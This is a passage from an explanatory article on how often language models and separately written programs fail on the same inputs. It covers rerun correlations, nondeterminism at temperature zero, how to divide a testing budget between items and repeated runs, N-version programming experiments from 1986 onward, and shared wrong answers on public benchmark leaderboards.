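Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, doubted that anyone could rely on this in practice. They mention one experiment with a negative correlation, but call it rather contrived because it used programs with deliberately inserted errors. They also point out that detecting the correlation took samples of 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other, which no ordinary software project would have. Large samples are easier to get with language models, because running a model 20 times costs far less than hiring 20 teams.

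Even with a positive covariance, a second model can be better than a second run. The square of θ_A − θ_B is never negative, and averaging it over inputs gives

E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]) / 2

A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of the two same-model pairs. But B can still be a worse backup for A than a second run of A. If B always fails on the hard inputs in the example, the mixed pair fails together on 8% of inputs, while two runs of A do so on 6.4%. This can't happen if both models have the same E[θ²]. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that at matched quality, a diverse group of models beats repeated runs of one.

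### Independent runs and independent failures

People use "independent" for two different claims, which causes confusion here. Runs are independent given the input if, on any fixed x, learning that one run failed doesn't change the probability that the other fails. Failures are independent across inputs if learning this doesn't change the probability when the input is drawn at random and we don't know its difficulty. In the example, the runs are independent given the input, but the failures are far from independent across inputs.

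Keeping models on separate servers, with no access to each other's output, makes their failures independent only for a given input. Littlewood and colleagues describe how early advocates of redundant software also relied on separation, keeping programming teams apart and wrongly expecting their programs to fail independently overall. The researchers give an example with four possible programs and five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and none of the programs fail on it. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs chosen independently fail together 0.37% of the time, about a hundred times the 0.0034% expected if their failures were independent.

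Runs can also be dependent given the input, and then the formulas above no longer hold. This can happen if B sees A's answer, as in the handovers between agents that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested, or if a provider stores an answer and returns it when the request is repeated. A temporary fault in a shared service could have the same effect.

An experimenter can check for this by running both models on the same item many times and pairing the runs by time. If runs made at the same moment fail together more often than runs of that item paired at random, something other than the item's difficulty connects them.

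### Correcting a correlation for luck

In the example, the right-or-wrong records from single runs have a covariance of 0.0548. Dividing it by p × (1 − p), or 0.0884, gives 0.62 for both the correlation and κ. Yet the two models have the same θ on every input, so the correlation between θ_A and θ_B is 1. The single-run values are lower because, on 32% of the hard inputs, one model fails by chance while the other succeeds.

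Anyone who compared 0.62 with a maximum of 1 would conclude that the models differ quite a lot. A fairer comparison is with the correlation between two runs of the same model, its rerun correlation:

r_AA = Var(θ_A) / [p_A × (1 − p_A)]

If r_AB is the correlation between single runs of A and B, dividing it by the square root of the product of the two rerun correlations removes the effect of luck:

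r_AB / √(r_AA × r_BB) = Cov(θ_A, θ_B) / √(Var(θ_A) × Var(θ_B))

The right-hand side is the correlation between θ_A and θ_B, which in the example is 0.62 / 0.62 = 1. Psychologists use the same formula, called the correction for attenuation, to adjust for unreliable tests.

The correction requires at least two runs of each model on each item. With more than two, the experimenter can estimate θ² as the fraction of pairs of different runs in which both runs fail. If a model fails in two runs out of five, one of the ten pairs consists of two failures, so the estimate is 0.1. Squaring the observed failure rate of 0.4 gives 0.16. This method overestimates θ² on average because it also pairs each run with itself.

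*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured rerun correlations on programming problems and found values from 0.59 to 0.95, depending on the model. If two models are both at the low end of this range, a single-run correlation of 0.55 between them corrects to 0.93, which means that they find almost the same problems hard. If both are at the high end, it corrects to only 0.58. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) found much stronger dependence between reruns of one model than between models from different families.

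The correction becomes unstable when the rerun correlations are small, because it divides by a number close to zero. Suppose the single-run correlation is 0.08 and both rerun correlations are estimated at 0.10. The corrected value is 0.8, but if the true rerun correlations could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, the corrected value could range from 0.53 to 1.6. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so a corrected value above 1 means that the estimates are too noisy or that the runs weren't independent given the input. If θ is constant, the correction is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

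Rare failures are also a problem, because a few items then determine every term. Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to estimate the rerun correlation on the other half, and were off by about 0.1 on average. An error of that size matters little when the rerun correlation is 0.74, their median, but it would make the correction useless if the correlation were 0.1.

An operator who runs each model once can predict joint failures without the correction. In the example, they will occur on 6.4% of inputs whatever the corrected correlation is. The correction is useful for deciding what to buy, because a corrected value near 1 suggests that a second model of similar quality will help little more than a second run of the first.

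### How much results change between runs

Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, and submitted every program to the site's judge. They ran each model five times per problem with each of two versions of the prompt. On average, all five runs passed or all five failed on 79.7% of problems. On the remaining fifth, a single run could have either passed or failed.

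Most of these problems therefore had a θ near 0 or 1, but the figure doesn't apply to other test conditions. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0.3 where the provider allowed it. Higher temperatures would produce more variation, as would a test with more problems of middling difficulty. Some of the variation may come from the judge, which rejects programs that run too long and can give different verdicts on identical code. On multiple-choice benchmarks, where timing doesn't affect the score, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) still reports low consistency when small models answer the same questions repeatedly.

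Repeated runs of the same prompt at temperature zero often give different text, even though the software always takes the most probable token. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), a prompt can produce different text depending on whether the server processes it alone or together with other requests.

The cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digits of the sum. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model performs a vast number of such sums. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how servers group incoming requests into batches to save time, and how the graphics processor uses an order of addition suited to the size of the batch. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on how busy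 the server is.

The difference is usually too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first. Every later token then depends on the changed one, so a change early in a calculation can lead to a different final answer.

Rounding causes this only when the order of addition changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab, who found that the individual calculations can be perfectly repeatable for a batch of a given shape. However, the batch that a request joins varies, and a user can't control that. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, doesn't help, because there are no random choices at temperature zero. Specially written routines can make the output identical in every batch, though *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that this has a drawback.

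These numerical effects also occur at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several graphics processors, models and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. It was similar across models, so the paper attributes differences in benchmark scores mainly to the models' underlying probabilities or the length of their answers.

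The greater problem with using temperature zero to measure shared failure is that it changes θ. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that at temperature zero each model in the example always does what it does most often at its usual temperature. Both would then fail on every hard input and no easy one. Their single-run correlation would rise from 0.62 to 1, and their joint failure rate from 6.4% to 10%. A test at temperature zero can therefore give a poor estimate of joint failures in a system that runs at a higher temperature, even if every result is repeatable.

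### Dividing a budget between items and runs

An experimenter who can afford 5,000 runs of a model could use 5,000 items once each or 1,000 items five times each. Which is better depends on where the uncertainty comes from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) separates the part due to the choice of questions from the part due to the randomness of the answers. For N items with R runs each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

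[Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)] / R] / N

Extra runs reduce only the second term, while extra items reduce both. In the running example, running 5,000 items once each gives a standard error of 0.42 percentage points, while running 1,000 items five times each gives 0.78. Even unlimited runs on the 1,000 items would only lower the standard error to 0.74.

Zhou and colleagues calculated the same limit for their programming problems. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model whose results varied most. But good new problems are often expensive to write and check, while another run is cheap. The researchers estimate that repetition becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and that five runs per problem would be best if a problem cost as much as 88 runs.

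Repeated runs add more information about joint failures than about a single model's failures, because two runs of A and two of B on one item can be paired in four ways. In the example, using more items is still better. Running both models once on 1,000 items gives a standard error of 0.78 percentage points for the joint failure rate, and running them twice on 500 items gives 0.98. If θ were 0.1 on every item for both models, repetition would give the smaller standard error, 0.24 points against 0.31. Real tests are usually closer to the example, since some items are much harder than others.

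A sensible plan is to run both models two or three times on some of the items, which gives the rerun correlations, and spend the rest of the budget on new items. Zhou and colleagues recommend much the same for measuring a single model.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared the accuracy of pairs of models on the same questions and found that random variation in the answers typically contributed more uncertainty to the difference than the choice of questions did. This is consistent with the LeetCode results, because subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels the difficulty that a question has for both models but not the random variation in each run. For two models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, Wang calculates that a difference must reach 11 percentage points to be significant if we run each model once and ignore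 that both answered the same questions. If we compare the models question by question and average over many runs, 2 to 4 points are enough.

The same finding is indirect evidence that models tend to fail on the same questions. The uncertainty due to the choice of questions depends on the variance of θ_A − θ_B, which is small only if nearly the same questions are hard for both models. Wang found that on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from random variation. For two models with the failure rate and rerun correlation of the running example, a ratio this small would require a correlation of at least 0.85 between θ_A and θ_B. Wang suggests that language models behave alike because developers train them on similar data by similar methods.

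In tests on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance in the estimated score to differences between questions. Spending the whole budget on new questions reduced the error only until the questions ran out. After that, further runs and different wordings of the prompt can still reduce the random part of the error.

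More elaborate designs adapt the calculation to the results. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats selected tasks and uses the disagreement between runs to bound the error, so it can report a narrower interval when the runs mostly agree. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, its intervals were a median of 30.6% narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

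### Why intervals must resample items

Five runs on one item give less information about new items than one run on each of five items, because runs on the same item share the same θ. If the first run fails, the others probably will too. Zhou and colleagues had 495 runs per model and prompt, and treating them as 495 separate observations gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting results on new problems. The error grows with the number of runs per problem. With thousands of runs on the same 99 problems, an interval calculated this way would shrink almost to nothing, although another 99 problems could still give a noticeably different failure rate.

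The remedy is to resample whole items in the bootstrap, as Klein and colleagues did with images, and to keep all runs of both models on an item together. For the corrected correlation, the single-run correlation and both rerun correlations must be recomputed in every resample because their errors are related. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that search for documents before answering. It repeats both the search and the reading of the results, but computes its intervals by resampling complete questions.

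Correct intervals can show that a ranking is much less certain than it appears. After resampling problems, Zhou and colleagues could not tell at the 95% level which model was better in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their table of 16 models.

Single items are sometimes too small a unit to resample. SWE-bench, a test of software repair, takes all its tasks from 12 code repositories, and other benchmarks ask several questions about one passage. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies a standard formula from survey research to such groups. If each group has m items and the correlation between results within a group is ρ, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for unrelated items. With ten questions per passage and a ρ of 0.2, this factor is 2.8, so 1,000 questions give about as much information as 360 unrelated ones. When questions share a passage, the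 experimenter should resample whole passages, keeping each passage's questions and runs together.

The items should stay fixed only when an operator cares about these particular inputs and no others, such as a complete list of the commands that a machine accepts. The choice of items then adds no uncertainty, and only the randomness of the runs matters. Zhou and colleagues counted lasting differences between problems as random variation, which made their pooled intervals about twice as wide as necessary for this purpose.

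## Experiments with programs written to the same specification

A language model's answers can vary from run to run, but a program it has written normally behaves the same way every time. An experimenter can therefore run the program on a million inputs and get a fixed record of its failures. Researchers collected such records for human-written programs long before language models could write code. They wanted to test N-version programming, a method that runs several programs written separately to the same specification and combines their outputs, usually by majority vote.

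### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately but used the same specification, and an earlier experiment had helped remove ambiguities from it. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out common mistakes.

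Knight and Leveson ran the accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared all 241 output values with those of a reference program. A difference in any value counted as a failure. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

To find the chance level for the whole group, they calculated the probability that two or more programs fail on the same input:

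P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

P₀ is the probability that no program fails, which under independence is the product of the 27 success rates. P₁ is the probability that exactly one fails. The paper doesn't give the expected count, but the formula yields about 127 joint failures in a million inputs, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) also calculates. The actual number was 1,255, or 100.51 standard deviations above the expected number. Exactly two programs failed on 551 of these inputs, and eight programs failed on two inputs.

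Students at different universities wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. Program 20 was therefore useless as a backup for program 8, although program 8 was right on 613 of the 936 inputs that program 20 failed.

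### Different mistakes on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the code, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Two students, for example, had to test whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. Both overlooked one of the two cases. One program failed on 231 inputs and the other on 37, because their code used the angle differently, but all 37 were among the 231.

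Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later published the full analysis of the faults in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990). Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others. More surprisingly, some programs failed together because of seemingly unrelated mistakes. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that certain inputs cause trouble in several parts of the solution at once. Such an input gives each programmer several chances to go wrong, and a vote among the programs can fail even if their mistakes differ. The analysis thus traced the varying difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's theory to actual lines of code.

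Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that Avizienis's group had never tested its own programs for independence, and that one of its specifications ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. A later NASA experiment, which used a method close to the one Avizienis recommended, also rejected independence. More testing may not help much either. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures, perhaps because people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

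### Whether voting pays without independence

Knight and Leveson had concluded that independence failed for their problem, but in 1997 the software engineer Les Hatton argued that several programs are often worth having anyway. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) sets out his reasoning. A developer with a fixed budget can pay for three ordinary programs or one of the highest quality. Even if the failures of the three overlap, a vote among them may still do better than the single high-quality program.

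On the 1986 data, the average program failed on about 700 inputs per million, while the average trio, deciding by majority, failed on 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, the average trio would have failed on about one input per million, an improvement of about 700-fold.

Hatton also expected the improvement to grow as programs became more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues checked this by removing the worst programs from the 1986 data one at a time. The improvement factor first fell from 19 to 7 and then rose, unevenly, to between 25 and 92. Much of the early fall came from removing the worst program. This halved the average program's failure rate but only slightly improved the average trio, because the other two members had already been outvoting the bad program on most inputs.

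The NASA data showed a different trend. They came from *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues, 1991), in which 20 programs ran under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. The improvement ranged from 2-fold to 64-fold and tended to be smaller when the programs were more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. But if the factor can vary this much, a developer can't assume that a factor of 19 found in one project will apply to another.

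Critical systems in airliners must not fail more than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at such low rates.

### The same specification given to coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing, running and correcting code. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model for one program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran these on a million random inputs.

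| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27, by students | 48, by coding agents |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | about 700 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs with two or more failures, by chance | about 127 | 115 |
| Inputs with two or more failures, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Standard deviations above chance | 100.5 | 29.2 |
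| Average failures of a trio that votes | 37 | 131 |

Joint failures occurred at 3.7 times the chance level, compared with ten times for the students' programs, so the agents' programs seem much closer to independence. Yet voting reduced their failures only by a factor of three, compared with 19 in 1986. The discrepancy arises because the test counts an input once, whether two programs fail on it or twenty.

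For the agents' programs, the number was often large. In each of the three languages, two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs. The total for all languages combined was 429, so these must be almost entirely the same inputs. The published results almost exactly match what would happen if 18 of the 48 programs all failed on these 419 inputs. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 5,406 contain at least two of those 18 programs, so their majority vote would fail on all 419 inputs. Those failures alone give an average of 130.96 per trio across all possible trios, and Ron and colleagues report 130.99.

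Voting did help on average. About 68% of trios had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. But more than half of the single programs' average of 387 failures comes from the one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average is about 173, and voting would reduce it only to between 123 and 136, depending on whether the excluded program belonged to the group of 18. The benefit in this experiment was mostly protection against one bad program, which is still useful to an operator who can't tell in advance which program is bad.

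Using a different agent or language made little difference to the overlap. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs had exactly the same failures in 65% of pairs from the same agent system, 55% of pairs from different systems, and 55% of pairs in different languages.

Most of the shared failures came from two conditions that ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but the smallest circle containing them has a radius of 5. If the permitted radius is 8, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit. The acceptance test was unlikely to catch a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million, because such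 a program has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle conditions are difficult rather than ambiguous, and two conditions that compare angles are a better example of ambiguity. A programmer can measure an angle from either side. Both ways give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but they sometimes give different answers with the limited-precision comparison that the specification requires. When the answers differ, a program fails if it measures from the opposite side to the reference program. Four students in 1986 had trouble with a similar comparison because they compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of numerical analysis and found no fault with the specification.

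In the new experiment, Ron and colleagues generated only one program for each combination of agent, model and language, so they can't say whether two programs from the same combination would have overlapped more than programs from different combinations.

### Twelve models on 224 contest problems

Nogueira and colleagues tested many more problems and had each model write several programs for each one. They began with 1,651 programming-contest problems and judged their difficulty from existing solutions by other models. They dropped 824 problems as too hard, 342 as too easy, 255 as too short, and six that had several valid outputs. For each of the remaining 224, twelve models wrote programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. There were three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for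 each combination of language and prompt, making 900 programs per problem and about 200,000 altogether.

Three basic tests served as the acceptance test and eliminated 40.8% of the programs. Another 40.2% passed every test, and the remaining 19% passed the basic tests but failed others. Changing the number of basic tests, or instead requiring programs to pass a certain share of all tests, didn't alter the main conclusions.

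Each problem had ten ordinary tests and, on average, 20.6 edge cases. For two programs that fail F_i and F_j of T tests, Nogueira and colleagues subtract the chance level, F_i × F_j / T, from the observed overlap O and divide by the standard deviation:

Z = (O − F_i × F_j / T) / √V, where V = F_i × F_j × (T − F_i) × (T − F_j) / [T² × (T − 1)]

Suppose one program fails three of ten tests and another fails four, including the same three. The expected overlap is 3 × 4 / 10, or 1.2. V is 3 × 4 × 7 × 6 / 900, or 0.56, so the standard deviation is 0.75 and Z is (3 − 1.2) / 0.75, or 2.4. If the programs shared only two failures, Z would be 1.1.

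Averaged over all pairs, Z was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Programs from the same model overlapped more than programs from different models, by 0.36 on ordinary tests and 0.78 on edge cases. The choice of prompt changed Z by only 0.03. The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 0.80, while Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, two of the weaker models, averaged 2.40.

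### What the Z score can't show

Most of the increase in Z on edge cases comes from the larger number of tests, although Nogueira and colleagues interpret it as stronger correlation. Z equals the ordinary correlation between the two failure records multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so it grows with T even if the correlation stays the same. With ten tests it can't exceed 3, and with 20.6 it can reach about 4.4. The two average Z values correspond to correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77. If the correlation had stayed at 0.68, the additional tests would still have raised Z to about 3.0. Correlations are therefore a better basis than Z for comparing test suites of different lengths.

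Z is also a poor guide to significance with so few tests. If two programs each fail one test out of ten and it is the same test, Z is 3. In a normal distribution, a value that high occurs about once in 700 times. But the two failures would fall on the same test by chance one time in ten.

The assumption that every test is equally hard is a more serious flaw. For example, a problem might have eight tests that every program passes and two hard ones that each program fails with a probability of one half, independently of the other programs. Among pairs in which both programs fail at least once, the average Z would be 1.8. This is close to the 2.04 that Nogueira and colleagues found for ordinary tests, even though the programs in this example fail each test independently.

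Failures overlap more between programs from the same model than between programs from different models. Difficulty alone can't easily explain this gap, because both kinds of pair faced the same tests, so the gap is better evidence of habits specific to a model. On ordinary tests, however, the correlations differ by only about 0.12.

The formula also gives no value if either program passes every test, so Z describes only pairs of faulty programs. It excludes about two thirds of the programs that passed the basic tests, because they were fully correct. These are the most useful backups for an operator, so she can't use Z to work out how often a second program would have given the right answer when the first failed.

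### How much of the possible gain voting achieved

The second measure used by Nogueira and colleagues, redundancy effectiveness, does include the correct programs. It compares the improvement from voting with the improvement that independent failures would have allowed:

effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single)

For a group of programs, R_vote is 1 if the majority passes every test and 0 otherwise, and R_single is the share of members that pass every test on their own. R_independent is the probability that the majority would pass every test if each program failed at its own rate, independently of the others and of the test.

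Suppose there are three programs and ten tests. One program is correct and the other two fail one test each, so R_single, the chance that a program picked at random is correct, is 1/3. If the failures were independent, both faulty programs would fail a given test with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The majority would then pass all ten tests with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90, so the expected gain from voting is 0.57. If the two programs fail different tests, the majority passes every test and voting adds 0.67, for an effectiveness of 1.17. If they fail the same test, the majority fails it too, and the effectiveness is −0.58 because voting does worse than picking a program at random.

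Single groups thus produce extreme values, so Nogueira and colleagues add up the actual gains over many groups and divide by the sum of the possible gains. The result was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. Diversity of models mattered most:

| What the group shares or mixes | Three programs, same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, same | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
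| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

All twelve models gained more from voting with other models' programs than from voting with more of their own. This measure treats all tests as equally hard, so part of the shortfall in gain comes from differences in test difficulty and would occur with any set of programmers.

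Voting raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. (The paper doesn't explain why the first figure is 0.88 when only 68% of the programs that passed the filter were fully correct.) Groups from a single model scored higher, at 0.92 and 0.94, because strong models had more programs left after the filter and so supplied more of these groups.

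No combination did better than the best model alone. GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini together reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. This is partly because of how majority voting works. In a group of three drawn from two models, one model supplies two of the programs, and if that is the weaker model, a fault shared by both its programs decides the vote. The result is still a serious practical objection to combining models, because testing them to find the best one costs less than running several programs indefinitely. Choosing models that fail on different tests does help. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had the highest effectiveness, 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. At the other extreme, voting among five programs from two weak models, Ministral-3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, made the results worse.

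### One fault, many failure patterns

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems to find out what had gone wrong. On one problem, most of the 34 faulty programs had the same underlying fault, even though the 34 showed 16 different patterns of failed tests. The task was to decide how values on a grid were connected, but these programs relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions and ignored the layout. Small differences in the code determined which tests exposed the mistake.

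On other problems the shared fault was obvious. For one problem, 254 programs counted through a loop instead of using a direct formula, and they all ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none.

Brilliant and colleagues had found the reverse, with different faults causing failures on the same inputs. The overlap between two programs' failure records therefore doesn't show whether they share a fault. For a vote, only the overlap on inputs that actually occur matters. A shared fault matters when the inputs change, because two programs that misread a grid's layout in slightly different ways on one set of tests may fail together on the next.

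### What executable tests allow and what contest problems omit

Experiments can be very large when a computer can run and score the tests without a human or judge model assessing the outputs. Knight and Leveson could detect failures that occurred twice in a million inputs. They estimated that their million inputs, each an unusual radar event, represented about twenty years of operation. Anyone can also reproduce a joint failure and look for its cause in the code.

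The reliability of the verdicts depends on the reference program and the choice of inputs. Knight and Leveson drew inputs from a distribution meant to resemble real use, so their failure rates estimate how often the programs would fail in that application. Nogueira and colleagues used a handful of tests per problem, many of them chosen to be awkward, so a program that fails three of ten tests won't necessarily fail on 30% of the inputs users give it.

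Nogueira and colleagues' choice of problems also affects their results. They removed the easy and very hard problems, leaving those that models often but not always fail, where overlap is easiest to measure. The twelve models didn't include the largest available, partly because of cost. The problems date from 2021, so some models may have seen solutions during training. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain the overlap, because a memorised solution would normally be correct, and the strongest models, which should have memorised the most, overlapped the least.

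They also argue that contest problems are a best case for independence, because each has a precise specification and one correct behaviour. If programs fail together on these problems, they should do so even more in ordinary software, where requirements are vague and keep changing. This is plausible for failures caused by misunderstood requirements. But a contest problem often has one central difficulty that every program must overcome, while a large system has many unrelated places to go wrong. These include the connections between components, which neither contest problems nor the 1986 task cover. Failures in large systems could therefore coincide less often, and these experiments can't show whether they do.

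All three experiments count a vote as failed when most of the programs fail, even if their wrong outputs differ. This is reasonable for a system that must always produce a correct answer. Other systems only need to detect that something is wrong, so only matching wrong outputs are dangerous for them. Knight and Leveson mention two such systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats and disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railway signals turned red when two programs gave different outputs.

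## Shared mistakes in benchmark records of language models

Public leaderboards test hundreds of language models on the same questions, and some publish every answer as well as the final scores. Researchers can download these records and look for shared failures without running any models. But because they can't change the models, if two models from one company make similar mistakes, they can't tell from the records whether the cause is shared training data, similar design or something else.

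Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed two leaderboards in this way. One belongs to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models that anyone can download and modify. They took the 500 most accurate of the 2,041 models on that leaderboard, dropped those without usable records, and kept at most five from any individual contributor, which left 349. The other is Stanford University's Helm, from which they used 71 models made by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For a third dataset, they had 20 models rate from 1 to 10 how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

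For each pair of models on a leaderboard, the study measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. Every Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among these at random would agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, and random agreement there is 12.7%.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
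| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Agreement from random wrong choices | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Pairs above the random level | 100% | 97.5% |

Some pairs agreed almost completely. Two Llama models from Meta had an agreement of 0.97, which is unsurprising because one is a version of the other that can also process images. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both failed on about 22% of the questions and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

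### Same question, same wrong answer

Agreement when both are wrong, which we can call s, is not a measure of how often two models fail together. The share of items on which they give the same wrong answer depends on both quantities:

P(same wrong answer) = p_AB × s

In the running example, models A and B both fail on 60 of 1,000 items. If s is 0.6, they give the same wrong answer on 36 of these and different wrong answers on 24. Someone comparing their outputs would see a difference on 104 items (the 24, plus the 80 that only one model fails) and would miss the 36 where both give the same wrong answer. If the models failed independently, both would fail on only about 10 items, but s could still be 1 if each of those items had one very tempting wrong option.

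Tempting wrong options are common in multiple-choice tests. A model that doesn't know the capital of Australia is more likely to pick Sydney than Perth. Suppose models that get a four-option question wrong pick the most tempting wrong option 75% of the time and each of the other two 12.5% of the time, and their choices are otherwise independent. Two such models will agree on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 59%, of the questions they both get wrong. This is almost exactly the Helm average, so tempting options could account for all of that agreement.

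Agreement on wrong answers is still a problem for anyone who compares outputs to detect errors, because the comparison misses an error that both models make. But s depends partly on how the question writers chose the wrong options, so a value from one test may not apply to another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one wrong option was attractive.

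Models can also give the same wrong answer when they have no list of options to choose from. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), all four models gave the same wrong answer on six of 198 problems. The paper excluded two of these problems and traced the errors on the other four to a shared convention or rule of thumb. In one, all the models calculated an energy per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. In another, they made the same assumption about an accelerating machine and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

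Some published figures for shared wrong answers use a chance level that is too low. *ADAGE* (2026) tested 14 models on questions about proverbs and reports the share of wrong answers that fell on the most popular wrong option. For the Amharic questions this share was above 0.50, which the paper compares with 0.33 for answers spread evenly over three wrong options. Random answers rarely spread evenly, and if ten models choose at random among three options, the most popular one gets 49% of the choices on average. The models' accuracy on the Amharic questions was near chance, so about ten of the 14 would be wrong on a typical question. A figure just above 0.50 would therefore be weak evidence of shared mistakes.

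Models may also choose certain answer letters more often regardless of the content. To account for this, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) shuffles each model's chosen letters among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and takes the agreement that remains as the chance level. Tempting options can still raise the observed agreement above that level. The test also needs many shared failures. The paper's models had only 46 questions in common, and one comparison, with 12 shared failures, was not statistically significant.

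### Provider, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to find out which pairs of models agree most. The regression estimates how much each characteristic adds to agreement when the others stay the same. They measured accuracy in standard deviations from the average model.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Average pair with nothing in common | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
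| Same base architecture | +0.076 | no data |
| First model one standard deviation more accurate | +0.014 | +0.055 |
| Second model one standard deviation more accurate | +0.013 | +0.054 |
| Product of the two accuracies | +0.023 | +0.026 |
| Variation explained | 34% | 61% |

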